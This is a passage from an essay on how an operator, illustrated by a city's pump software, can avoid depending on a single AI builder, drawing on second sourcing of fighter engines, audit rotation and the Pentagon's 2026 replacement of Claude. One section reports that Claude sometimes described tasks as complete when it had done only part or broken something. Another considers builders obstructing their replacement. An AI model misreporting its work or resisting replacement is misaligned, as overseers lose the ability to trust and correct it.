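Next, suppose A writes the specification and the tests while B, C and D write and maintain all the code. The city can now replace B, C or D, but A decides what counts as correct. If A's specification gives the wrong safe pressure for a pipe, three parallel versions of the code will all use it, and a majority vote will confirm it. The ordinary drill won't reveal the problem either, because it starts by freezing the specification.

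The city therefore needs a separate drill for the specification. It could ask C to amend A's text to cover the new reservoir and explain every rule that the change affects. If neither C nor anyone on the staff can explain why a rule is there, A has become indispensable even though it wrote none of the code. Ideally, the city's own engineers would write the specification, because it describes what the city wants.

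### The layer that makes models interchangeable

Many developers put a piece of software, called an integration layer, between their program and the models so that they can switch models easily. The layer translates each request into the format the chosen model requires. A city with such a layer could replace A's model with B's by changing a setting. But every request would then pass through the layer, and whoever maintains it may become the one party the city cannot replace.

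*Harness Engineering* describes this trade-off in coding agents that use LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many vendors' models. These agents can switch models quickly, but they depend on LiteLLM to keep its connections up to date.

A shared layer can also fail for everyone at once. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM with hidden code that stole passwords and access keys. Programmers were downloading the library more than 95 million times a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post by the software company Mozilla.ai. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected 434,000 automated software pipelines. An operator that kept the keys to five vendors' models behind this library could have lost all five at once. The attackers were outsiders, not the library's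 maintainers, but the attack shows how a single shared part can undo the benefit of having several builders.

If the city could choose among a great many models but only one party could maintain the layer, that party would have about 50 of the city's 100 units, as much as a sole builder would. Palantir has this kind of position at the Pentagon, where it kept its platform while the models changed. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes the company's technology chief as saying the change had no operational impact.

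One answer is for the operator to own the layer above the models. Smith (2026), in *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In*, argues that universities should control the rules for identity, data and privacy and let different models work underneath. Smith's example is UNSW Sydney, which is providing ChatGPT Edu to more than 80,000 students and staff while developing an environment for several models. *Open Source Is Not a Virtue*, another Mozilla.ai post, similarly recommends open-source layers, because an operator can inspect and change them even if the company behind them is sold. Mozilla.ai is building such a layer, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. The argument is still sound but incomplete, because owning the code is not enough if only one builder understands it.

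The city should keep the layer small and, as part of the drill, have a successor replace it completely within the time limit. This is feasible for fairly small software. *Harness Engineering* found coding agents whose developers had written their own connections to many vendors instead of using a shared library.

The city can also keep as much as possible out of the layer. *GENESIS* (2026), a system of AI agents for research on mobile networks, stores its agents' instructions as plain text. Its developers expect that switching to another agent product would mostly mean connecting it to the same files, and note that such products are converging on common names for those files. If the city keeps its pump rules in plain text on its own machines, any builder can read them, with or without the layer.

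Split assignment creates a similar problem inside the pump software. Somebody has to write the code that passes the forecast to the schedule and the schedule to the screen. If a fifth builder writes it and nobody can replace that builder, the city's share falls from 20 with four essential builders to 16.7 with five.

### A person or an open-weight model in reserve

A city that cannot afford four builders could use one and keep an open-weight model in reserve, which is cheaper. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, so the city could run it on its own machines and no vendor could take it away. The model can sit unused for a year without getting worse, and the city pays no fee to keep it.

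It may not be good enough, however. All three successors in KC and Budathoki's main experiment were open-weight models small enough to run on modest hardware. They completed 14% to 24% of the unfinished repairs they took over when they had only the files, and 24% to 28% when they had the most helpful kind of record. Larger open-weight models would presumably do better, but they would need more expensive hardware.

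A reserve builder that is weaker than the main one also needs different documents than a stronger successor would. Ganz and colleagues had a weaker model take over from a stronger one. With Claude, the weaker model kept 50% of the stronger one's advantage when it had the full log and 28% when it didn't. With GPT, it kept 79% with the log and 53% without it. The city should therefore store complete logs for its reserve, even though it might withhold them from a more capable replacement.

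People can still take over from AI builders in many projects. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that AI agents do only about 17% of the maintenance on the files they create. It also found that these files change less often than human-written ones, possibly because developers avoid code they find hard to understand. More encouragingly, when new developers added features to existing programs in *Echoes of AI* (2025), the health of the resulting code did not differ significantly whether or not the original author had used an AI assistant. But those assistants worked with a person who presumably understood the result, and a city whose AI builder works alone has no such person.

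A human maintainer is slower than a model, costs a salary, and loses the skill without practice. A sole human maintainer may also become indispensable. But a person is less likely to share a model's blind spots, can run the pumps by hand while the software is down, and reduces the city's dependence on AI builders in general.

If the city can afford both, the model could make most of the repairs while the person judges whether they are right. If it has to choose, it should keep the person. Someone has to decide what the specification should require, plant the fault for each drill and judge the repair. If an AI builder did this for the others, the city would have to be able to replace that builder too.

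## What second suppliers and forced rotation have achieved outside AI

The US military has often paid a second company to make something it could already buy from the first, and the European Union makes listed companies change their auditors after a set number of years. Researchers have studied how both practices affected price and quality. Their results can test the first two premises, that a supplier has less power when the buyer can replace it and that dividing the work among suppliers makes them replaceable.

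### The fighter engine competition

In the late 1970s, only Pratt & Whitney supplied engines for the US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. Its F100 engine was powerful for its weight, but it sometimes stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. This was most dangerous in the F-16, which has only one engine. The F100 also wore out quickly. As Camm describes in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (1993), a case study for the research organisation RAND, the Air Force and Pratt could not agree on who should pay to fix these faults. According to Rodriguez (2025) in the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal*, Pratt argued that the engine met its specification and that the Air Force should cover the full cost. With no other supplier, the Air Force restricted how its pilots flew and paid for the extra maintenance.

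General Electric (GE) had lost the earlier contests for these aircraft and had built a demonstration engine with its own money. In 1979 the Air Force began paying to develop it. According to Rodriguez, nobody then expected GE's engine to compete for orders, and the Air Force mainly wanted a threat that would make Pratt more cooperative. The threat worked before GE had sold any of the engines, when Pratt offered in December 1982 the kind of fixed-price contract with warranties that it had refused a few years earlier. The Air Force turned the offer down because it expected better terms from a real competition.

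In 1983 the Air Force asked both companies to price about 2,000 engines over six years, with separate prices for different shares of the work. It then committed to only one year at a time, so either company could win a larger share of the next year's order by cutting its price or improving its service. Rodriguez lists the yearly orders.

| Fiscal year | GE engines | Pratt engines | GE's share |
|---|---|---|---|
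| 1985 | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| 1986 | 184 | 159 | 54% |
| 1987 | 205 | 160 | 56% |
| 1988 | 147 | 181 | 45% |
| 1989 | 100 | 159 | 39% |
| 1990 | 39 | 70 | 36% |

Pratt almost got no orders in the first year, because it had raised its price steeply for anything less than the whole order. The Air Force gave it a quarter of the engines anyway, to keep it in the competition. *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that this split cost more than giving the whole order to either company. The two offers were comparable for a full order, but GE offered a better warranty on a partial one.

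The warranties, which were new, made the companies pay if parts failed early. Camm reports that the warranties forced both companies to reveal how well they expected their engines to perform. People who worked on the engines told Camm that they would have designed the engines the same way without a warranty.

Both new engines were much more reliable than the old F100. Mechanics removed the old engine from the aircraft 7.3 times per 1,000 flight hours. Camm gives 3 to 4 removals for GE's engine and 3.6 to 4.4 for Pratt's improved one. The hottest parts lasted 4,000 cycles instead of 1,800, and the stalls almost disappeared. These figures date from 1986, when the engines were just reaching squadrons, so they are little guide to how the engines aged.

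Rivalry may not explain all of Pratt's improvement, because the Air Force was already paying Pratt under a separate programme to make the F100 last longer. Amick (2005), in *The Next Great Engine War*, reviews six studies of the competition. All six conclude that it was a success, but one raises the question of whether the money spent on GE's engine would have done more good if spent on repairing Pratt's. That would have meant accepting Pratt's position that the Air Force should pay for the repairs.

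The savings are more disputed. In *Defense Acquisitions*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, Sullivan (2007) reported that in the first four years the Air Force spent nearly 30% less on buying engines and about 16% less on operating and supporting them than it had originally estimated. If those estimates were too high, the real savings were smaller. Brian Leginus, in one of the studies Amick reviewed, found that engine prices fell after the competition began but could not show that competition was the reason. Rodriguez considers it hard to establish whether the Air Force saved the $3 billion it had predicted over 20 years. An article in Breaking Defense (2026) on the Pentagon's renewed interest in second suppliers still repeats a figure of $2–3 billion.

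The evidence about power is stronger. Camm explains that a sole supplier could have used any surprise to reopen the contract on better terms for itself. With two suppliers, each knew that the Air Force could respond by buying more from the other. This supports the first premise. But the Air Force had this power mainly over future orders. Because the two engines were not interchangeable in the F-16, as Amick notes, an aircraft built for GE's engine still needed GE. Split assignment would likewise give the city power mainly over future orders.

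In the same decade, the US Navy tried a different kind of second sourcing by hiring Pratt to build GE's F404 engine from GE's design. Officials told GAO that this made the companies somewhat more responsive but was a poor form of competition, since there was only one design. One study that Amick reviews attributes the failure to GE, which had no incentive to give a competitor complete assembly instructions. An AI builder or its vendor may have just as little incentive to write good documentation for a successor.

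### The second engine that the Pentagon cancelled

Congress wanted competition for the F-35's engine from the start. Pratt & Whitney developed one engine, and GE and Rolls-Royce developed another that would fit the same aircraft. The Pentagon first tried to cancel the second engine in its 2007 budget, but Congress kept paying for it until 2011.

The argument was about how much competition would have to save to cover its cost. Sullivan estimated that Pratt's engine alone would cost $53.4 billion over the rest of the programme, in 2002 dollars. A second engine would add $3.6 billion if the companies split the orders 70/30, and competition would have to save 10.3% to recover that. An equal split would add $4.5 billion and require a saving of 12.3%. Both percentages allow for the costs coming early and the savings late. Sullivan thought savings of this size were realistic, given the results of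 the earlier competition. GAO's 2010 update raised the estimated extra cost to between $4.5 billion and $5.7 billion but barely changed the saving needed, which was 10.1% to 12.6%.

Other estimates of the necessary saving are much higher. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009) reports that the Pentagon's cost analysts put it at 25%, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre, at 40% of the cost of buying the engines. Much of the difference depends on what the companies would compete for. In Sullivan's figures, $4.5 billion is about 8% of the total cost of the engine programme but 26% of the $17.6 billion for the engines themselves. Most of the remaining cost is for keeping them running. Both the Pentagon's analysts and the Institute thought the second engine was unlikely to save money unless the companies also competed for that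 long-term support. A city that held a competition to write its software and then left the winner to maintain it for ten years would make the same mistake of leaving long-term support out of the competition.

According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011), the Pentagon expected to spend another $2.9 billion on the second engine by 2016 and decided that the savings would probably not justify it. Rodriguez reports that by the end of 2020, 20 aircraft were out of service for maintenance on Pratt's engine, and that the programme office expected to be 800 working engines short by 2030 if nothing changed. The causes included a flawed turbine coating, too little repair capacity, and aircraft systems that needed more cooling than the engine's designers had planned for. GE's engine might have had problems of its own, and the extra cooling would have strained any engine. But the Pentagon no longer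 had the option of buying more GE engines while Pratt fixed the faults in its own.

The strongest objection to a second engine, its cost, mostly does not apply to AI builders. Of the $4.5 billion for an equal split, $1.4 billion would have paid to finish developing the second engine, and $3 billion would have gone to the slower learning of two factories that each made fewer engines. Only about $0.13 billion was for support such as spare parts, training and repair depots. An AI vendor has already developed its model and can run another copy for the city cheaply, so the city's main extra cost is handovers and coordination.

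But the city has less influence than the Air Force had. Pratt and GE redesigned their engines because the Air Force was a huge customer and foreign air forces tended to follow its choice. A large AI vendor would hardly notice losing one water department. The city can still protect itself by leaving, but it should not expect the threat to improve the vendor's model. It is even less clear that a model would behave better because it might lose work.

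### Experience curves and bids for half the work

A company usually gets better at making something as it makes more of it, and an experience curve describes how the cost of each unit falls as a result. For engines, Amick gives a typical curve of 70–75%, meaning that each time total output doubles, the cost of a unit falls to 70–75% of what it was. On a 75% curve, if the first engine costs 100, the second costs 75, the fourth 56 and the sixteenth 32.

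The curve makes second sourcing expensive in two ways. One factory could make 16 engines for about 764, while two factories making eight each would need about 960 in total. And if a company starts from nothing after its rival has made 16 engines, its first engine will cost 100 while the rival's next will cost 31, so the rival can charge far more than its own costs and still underbid the newcomer.

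*Second sourcing and the experience curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a government that buys a new weapon in two stages. The company that developed the weapon makes the first batch under contract, then a second company bids against it for the rest. Unlike the government, the developer knows its own costs, and it may claim that they are high. The government can resist such a claim, even if the second company is a weak competitor, because it can abandon the new weapon and buy an existing one that costs more. For the city, the equivalent would be the open-weight model or human maintainer it keeps in reserve, which may be worth having even if it is worse than any of the main builders.

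A buyer also has more influence over an AI builder's experience curve than over a factory's. A factory's experience is in its workers and machines, which a buyer can't hand to a competitor, but the city can give an AI builder's notes and logs to a successor, who can then start partway down the curve.

Asking two suppliers to bid for shares of an order creates a different problem. Suppose it costs each of two companies 100 to fill a whole order, but only 45 to fill half, because half requires no overtime. If the buyer always gives the whole order to the lowest bidder, competition pushes the price down to 100. If the buyer also accepts bids for half, each company can bid 110 for the whole order and 55 for half. The buyer then takes the two halves for 110, and each company makes a profit of 10. Neither has a reason to undercut the other, because winning the whole order would require a bid just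 under 110 and earn just under 10. The buyer pays 110 for work that costs the companies 90, although they never discussed their prices.

Anton and Yao (1989), in *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation*, found this combination of low costs and "strong collusive features" when suppliers know each other's costs. Anton and Yao (1992), in *Coordination in split award auctions*, extended the analysis to suppliers that know only their own costs. Either supplier can still veto a split by asking a very high price for its part, so a split requires both to coordinate their bids. Pratt in effect attempted such a veto in 1983 when it asked a steep price for a partial order, but the attempt failed because the Air Force was willing to pay extra to keep two suppliers.

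Splitting an order can still be the buyer's best choice. Anton and Yao point out in their 1989 paper that it may affect how much the suppliers invest beforehand, which can outweigh the higher price. A third bidder also helps, because in the example a third company that won nothing at these prices would bid lower. The city could invite several AI vendors to bid, and since many sell at published prices, it may not need an auction at all. This theory concerns the prices that companies set, not whether the models themselves could coordinate.

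### The record on missiles

The US military has bought many missiles from two suppliers, which allows a broader test than one engine competition. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, followed a set of tactical missile programmes over time. The military turned to a second supplier more often after the first had shown quality problems, and also where the two would have found it hard to coordinate their prices, so a simple comparison of missiles with one and two suppliers would be misleading. After correcting for this, Lyon found that second suppliers significantly reduced what the government paid.

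An earlier working paper by Lyon, *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (2000), found no apparent savings from a second supplier on simple missiles, but complex ones became cheaper by about the seventh year. It did not determine how much the government had spent on teaching the second company to make the missiles.

Two student papers from Virginia Tech show why studies of second suppliers can disagree. *The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988) examined five parts of the Sidewinder missile and found that the original supplier cut its prices more after a second one arrived. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) examined four missile programmes and found that the government lost money on all of them. Both can be right, because a supplier may cut its prices by less than the competition costs.

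A city should break even in much less than seven years, because it would not have to build a second factory or train its workers. It could not wait that long anyway, since vendors replace their models within months. The most relevant finding may be that the military tended to add a second supplier because the first had let it down, and by then the first had years of experience that the second lacked. A city that waits for its only AI builder to fail before trying another will be in a similar position.

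### Forced changes of auditor

Unlike second sourcing, which keeps two suppliers available, audit rotation forces a company to replace its auditor even when it is satisfied with the current one. Auditors check a company's accounts for investors, but the company pays them. Lawmakers worry that an auditor who has kept the same client for decades will become reluctant to challenge it.

EU Regulation 537/2014 normally lets one firm audit a listed company, bank or insurer for at most ten years. Member states can extend this to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. After that, neither the firm nor any other member of its network within the EU may audit the company for four years. A city that rotates AI builders needs a similar rule for brands that share a base model.

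Italy has required companies to rotate audit firms since 1975. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) compared fees, hours and the quality of audited earnings before and after these changes. The outgoing firm charged 7% more than normal in its final year and did not reduce its effort or quality. The new firm charged 16% less than normal in its first year and worked 17% more hours, so it earned about 28% less per hour. Its later fees were above normal and more than cancelled out the discount. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the auditor's tenure.

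The outgoing auditors raised their prices, which fits the concern that a supplier will behave worse when it knows its contract is ending, but they kept up their work. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, an article by Zanella from Bocconi University, describes another Italian study, in which Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta compared the three successive three-year terms that an audit firm could serve. Quality was highest in the third term, after which the client could not reappoint the firm. The researchers' explanation is that auditors who hope for another term have a reason to please the client.

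It would be a mistake to expect the same of AI builders. A company may reward its auditor for overlooking a problem, so an auditor who can't be reappointed is freer to be strict. The city wants its pumps to work and would reappoint a builder for good maintenance, so the prospect of more work should normally improve a builder's behaviour. Economists also know that auditors want fees and a good reputation, while nobody can be sure what goals a model has. Some of the improvement in the third term could also come from the auditor knowing the client best by then.

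The effort of learning about a new client applies more directly to AI builders. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, describes a trade-off in which rotation brings a fresh perspective but gives auditors less reason to learn about a particular client. A builder with a four-month turn might also have little reason to learn why two pumps never run together. A model can read the city's code and documents much faster than a team of auditors can get to know a company, but if its early work is worse, that loss should be included in the staff-days counted for each handover. In the earlier calculation of turn length, doubling that total from 40 to 80 staff-days would lengthen the best turn from 4 months to 5.7.

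The wider evidence does not settle whether audit rotation is worthwhile. A review of several countries' experience for ICAS, the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, found the evidence on audit quality and independence inconclusive, although rotation may make auditors look more independent. *The audit mandatory rotation rule* (Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio, 2015) concluded that researchers had not shown that the benefits outweighed the costs. The United States requires audit firms to rotate the partner in charge of an audit but lets companies keep the same firm, which is rather like changing the version of an AI model while keeping the vendor.

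For AI builders, these studies are better evidence of the costs of rotation than of its benefits. A company can normally keep operating if its auditor leaves, so it doesn't depend on the auditor the way a city can depend on the only builder able to change its software. Rotation could reduce a builder's retained power even if it doesn't improve audits, but the Italian figures don't measure that effect.

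### Rules on exit plans and multiple suppliers

Current rules on buying technology require less than either practice. Under Article 6(9) of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms may adopt a strategy for using several technology suppliers, which should show their main dependencies and explain their choice of suppliers. For services that support critical functions, Article 28(8) requires firms to have the tested exit plans described earlier, identify alternatives, and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. In the United States, the White House budget office's memo on buying AI relies on the contract terms described earlier. Neither set of rules requires a buyer to keep a second supplier at work, which was the source of the Air Force's power over Pratt. For AI builders, a tested exit plan could achieve much of the same effect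 at lower cost, provided that another builder changes the software during the test.

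## The cost of replacing and coordinating AI builders

A builder can extract at most what the operator would lose by switching builders. The pump example assumed this loss was 20 units. In 2026 the US military had to replace its main AI vendor, which gives some idea of what a real switching cost consists of.

### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the security requirements for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them. The military also had three other companies' models, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, but only for unclassified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

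Emil Michael, the under secretary who later called this reliance a mistake, says the leadership recognised it only after January 2026. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part in the US raid that captured Venezuela's president. Michael worried that the software might go down, or that a safeguard might make the model refuse, during the next operation. Anthropic told Axios that it had not discussed specific operations with the department, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters. Whichever account is right, the department recognised its dependence only when it considered how losing the model could disrupt an operation.

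Rivals could not easily replace Anthropic. A senior official conceded to Axios that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Michael said this was also because Anthropic had sent engineers to work alongside its customers, while its competitors had pursued such customers less aggressively.

### The six-month phase-out

On 27 February, after talks over contract terms failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. The formal notice, quoted in Fortune (2026), made the designation "effective immediately", but the military kept using Claude in its war with Iran. The department evidently expected to lose more by stopping at once than by keeping a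 vendor it had just called a security risk, which is a strong sign that its switching cost was high.

The same president's order was less disruptive for other departments. State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services said they stopped using Anthropic's products on 2 March, the next working day after the order, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. They had probably built less around Claude, and other vendors' models were already available for unclassified work.

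Estimates for the military were much longer. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other models. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying the affected systems could take months. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

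A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that removing one model and installing another is simple. But the replacement has to pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system takes months.

The software around the model had to change too. Palantir's Maven platform ran on Claude and used prompts and automated workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. One of Reuters' sources expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the platform. Elsewhere in the department, developers stood to lose agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data. Staff went back to doing some of this work by hand, with tools such as Excel.

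Many users did not want to switch. Reuters found some delaying the move and others preparing to return to Claude once the dispute was over. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Anthropic did not have to do anything to cause this reluctance. People who like a builder and have arranged their work around it may resist replacing it, and a city manager who orders a rotation should expect some of this from the pump room staff.

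After a change of model, staff also have to learn which mistakes to check for. People who have used one model for months know which of its answers need a second look, and Kahn worried that they would go on checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. A city that changed builders every four months would put its staff in that position three times a year. This is a reason to prefer the cheaper drill described earlier, in which a second builder repairs a copy of the software while the first one stays.

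### How long the replacement took

On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems. On 10 September, a week after the six months from Hegseth's designation ran out, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 11 October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the department had replaced Claude.

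The whole move therefore took between six and seven months, about half of Saunders' lower figure. But Saunders was estimating the time to certify a new system, and the department was in an unusual hurry. Michael also did not say whether his 90% referred to systems, users or tasks.

The date Maven stopped using Claude is less clear. In September, Michael said it had happened "months ago" but gave no date. In March, Reuters' source had expected Palantir to rebuild parts of the platform, and in June the department was still testing replacements. If Maven was still waiting for a replacement in June, it switched that summer at the earliest, no more than a few months before Michael spoke. If it had already switched by June, Palantir needed about three months at most. Planners would reach quite different estimates of how fast an operator can replace the model inside a large platform, depending on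 which is true.

Both men have an interest in calling the change painless. Michael led the negotiations that failed. Sankar's company, Palantir, sells the ability to switch models, and Stan reports that in the same interview Sankar credited that ability with driving the company's commercial growth. The people who predicted trouble were not neutral either. Many of them preferred Claude, and Saunders had helped the military adopt AI chatbots. The dates are therefore more reliable than anyone's account of the move.

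Reports on the quality of the replacements conflict. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. This is weak evidence about which model is better, because the official blamed the government platform, which did not allow users to build agents or connect the models to their email.

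The city can use this case to estimate what it would lose by replacing a builder. Suppose the replacement takes six months. If the old builder keeps working until the new one is ready, and the disruption reduces the software's usual benefit by a fifth, the city loses 10 of its 100 units. If it had no software for those six months, it would lose 50. The Pentagon allowed a period of overlap, so its loss was closer to the first kind.

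Michael concluded in March that he wanted every vendor on the same terms because he needed redundancy. By October the department was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and according to Sankar the people who build applications choose among them. Adding models takes time because each addition needs its own approval. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI product joined the list of tools for unclassified work only after months of security testing. But an operator that has a second vendor approved in advance gets through that testing while its first builder is still at work.

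### A suspension without notice

Anthropic's customers had no such overlap in June 2026. On 12 June the White House banned all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the company's two latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic paused access to both models for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The suspension lasted almost three weeks.

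Earlier that month Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said many companies with access were using it to look for weaknesses in their own software and test their defences. Within two days, more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google, which sells competing models, had signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. They complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, so they apparently did not regard the alternatives as equivalent.

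If the city's pump schedule had to call Fable 5 every hour and was useless without it, the city would lose about 6 of the 100 yearly units in three weeks without Fable 5. The pumps would have run as before if Fable 5 had only written the schedule.

The order also covered two models, so a city with Fable 5 as its builder and Mythos 5 in reserve would have lost both on the same day. A contract that promised six months' notice would not have helped against a government order. A vendor's nationality could matter as much as its brand, because a city outside the United States with five American vendors could lose all of them to one directive if a future order covered their models as well. Such a city has good reason to keep an open-weight model on its own machines, even a weaker one.

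The Pentagon gave up Claude after a dispute of its own, but an operator can also lose a model because of an order from a government it has no dispute with. Either can happen even if the vendor doesn't want to exploit anyone. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to help the Pentagon make a smooth transition.

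None of these reports describes Claude delaying its removal, withholding what it knew from a successor, or bargaining for anything. Michael suggested that a rogue developer could "poison the model", but a person would be doing that. If a safeguard had made Claude refuse an order, the model would have been applying limits that its vendor had set. Claude also had little opportunity to obstruct its replacement. Kahn described the military's version as closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent, with no connection to weapons. Its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how a builder would behave if it maintained a system alone for years.

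### Taking over code that an AI helped to write

Much of the Pentagon's delay came from approvals and habits. A city has fewer approvals to obtain, so a larger part of its switching cost may come from the code. *Echoes of AI*, the experiment that found no significant difference in code health, also measured how long developers took to extend code they hadn't written. Developers first added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Then 75 other developers extended the resulting code without AI.

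The median newcomer needed 136 minutes with AI-assisted code and 173 minutes with code written without AI. Chance could easily have produced this difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The target was 128 newcomers, but the experiment had only 75, which gave it a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The results make a very large slowdown from AI-assisted code unlikely, at least for a task of a few hours, but a moderate one is still possible.

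The amount of code is a separate problem. No developer without AI added more than 660 lines for the first task, while four developers with AI added more than 2,000, and one of them added 10,788. About nine-tenths of that was comments, tests and a large library, and the result scored very well on code health, but a successor would still have to work out which tenth mattered. The average operator might never meet such a case, but one such builder is enough to make a city's handover expensive.

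Several newcomers also lost time before they started on the code. One spent 12 to 16 hours learning how the tools had changed since they last used Java, and another spent about six hours setting up an environment to run the program. The two most common kinds of comment in the exit survey were about unfamiliar tools and troublesome setup. An AI builder would get through this faster, but it would still need a working copy of the system, with realistic data and the right version of every supporting program. The city can keep such a copy ready, and the simulated pumps it uses for drills would serve as one.

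The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents became common. The agent experiments described earlier are closer to the city's situation, but they also used short tasks. A careful city would treat its own drill times as better evidence than any of these studies.

### Several builders at work at once

Replacing a builder occasionally takes extra work. Split assignment and parallel versions also require ongoing coordination, because several builders have to work on one system at the same time.

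Some of this cost comes from the connections between components. In the pump software, the forecast feeds the schedule, and the schedule and the alarms both feed the operator screen. If one builder maintains everything, it knows both ends of each connection. With four builders, two of them must agree on any change to the data that passes through a connection, and somebody has to test the result.

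Suppose a sensor fails and Builder A's forecast has no data for an hour. The forecast sends a zero, which Builder B's schedule treats as no demand for water, so it stops the pumps. If the specification did not cover missing data, both builders have followed it, and each can reasonably blame the other. The same fault could occur with a single builder, but the city would know whom to ask for the repair.

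*Jas* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project in which Hickey, a software developer, used Claude to write five versions of the same drawing program in several programming languages. The versions differed in what happened after a user dragged a colour's saturation down to zero, which turns any colour grey. Two versions reset the hue, so a user who had been working in green and raised the saturation again got red. Two others kept the green. The specification could be read either way, so Hickey had to decide which was right and write it down. Hickey also found that Claude tended to choose one reading of the specification confidently without mentioning the other, so such gaps stayed hidden until somebody compared the versions.

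Each builder also has to learn the background separately. Claude had no memory of earlier sessions except through files, and Hickey's project accumulated 57 of them over seven weeks, recording decisions, preferences and past mistakes. In long sessions the model sometimes brought back ideas Hickey had already rejected. Four models from different vendors will need at least as much help to stay consistent with one another as this one needed to stay consistent on its own. The city should keep these records itself, in a form all the models can read, instead of leaving each builder with its own.

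A reviewer that lacks the background can do harm. Hickey sometimes let Claude pass part of a job to subagents, which are further runs of the model with their own working memory. They were useful for bounded jobs, such as finding every use of a name in the code, but poor at judging design because they did not have the reasons behind it. When they reviewed the Swift version, they repeatedly reported a correct piece of code as a bug, and in one recorded case their proposed change would have broken something that worked. Missing context seems to have caused this, so a reviewer from another vendor could make the same mistake.

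One builder also can't safely rely on another's account of its work. Hickey found that Claude occasionally reported a task as complete when it had done only part of it or had damaged something else, and learned to inspect the changes instead of the summary. When several builders share a system, somebody has to make that inspection wherever one builder depends on another. As mentioned earlier, code review had already become the bottleneck at firms that used coding agents in far simpler arrangements.

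Differences in style add a little more work. One builder might record pressure in bar and another in pascals, or each might report errors in its own way. Tests and automatic formatting can remove much of this before anyone reads the code, but the next builder still has to learn how the previous one organised the program.

Suppose the city makes 100 changes a year, and 30 of them affect two components. If each of those 30 takes two extra staff-days to agree and test, split assignment adds 60 staff-days of coordination a year. Rotating builders every four months requires three handovers a year, which take 120 staff-days at the earlier figure of 40 each. Split assignment takes half as much staff time in this example, which may be why it looks attractive, but it leaves the city with several builders it cannot lose. To change that, the city would have to add rotation and its 120 staff-days.

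These numbers are illustrative, and the comparison could easily reverse. If 80 of the 100 changes crossed a boundary, coordination would take 160 staff-days, more than rotation would. The city can roughly estimate which would take more staff time by counting how many of last year's changes affected more than one component. It should also draw the boundaries where few changes cross them. For example, the same builder might handle both the forecast and the schedule, which often have to change together.

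### The price of another version

Parallel versions used to be the most expensive of these arrangements. Hickey argues that people largely abandoned N-version programming mainly because of this cost, and that AI has removed the cost. The five versions took one person about 120 to 160 hours of evening work over seven weeks in April and May 2026. Hickey estimates that a competent developer without AI would have needed one to two years of full-time work for a single version.

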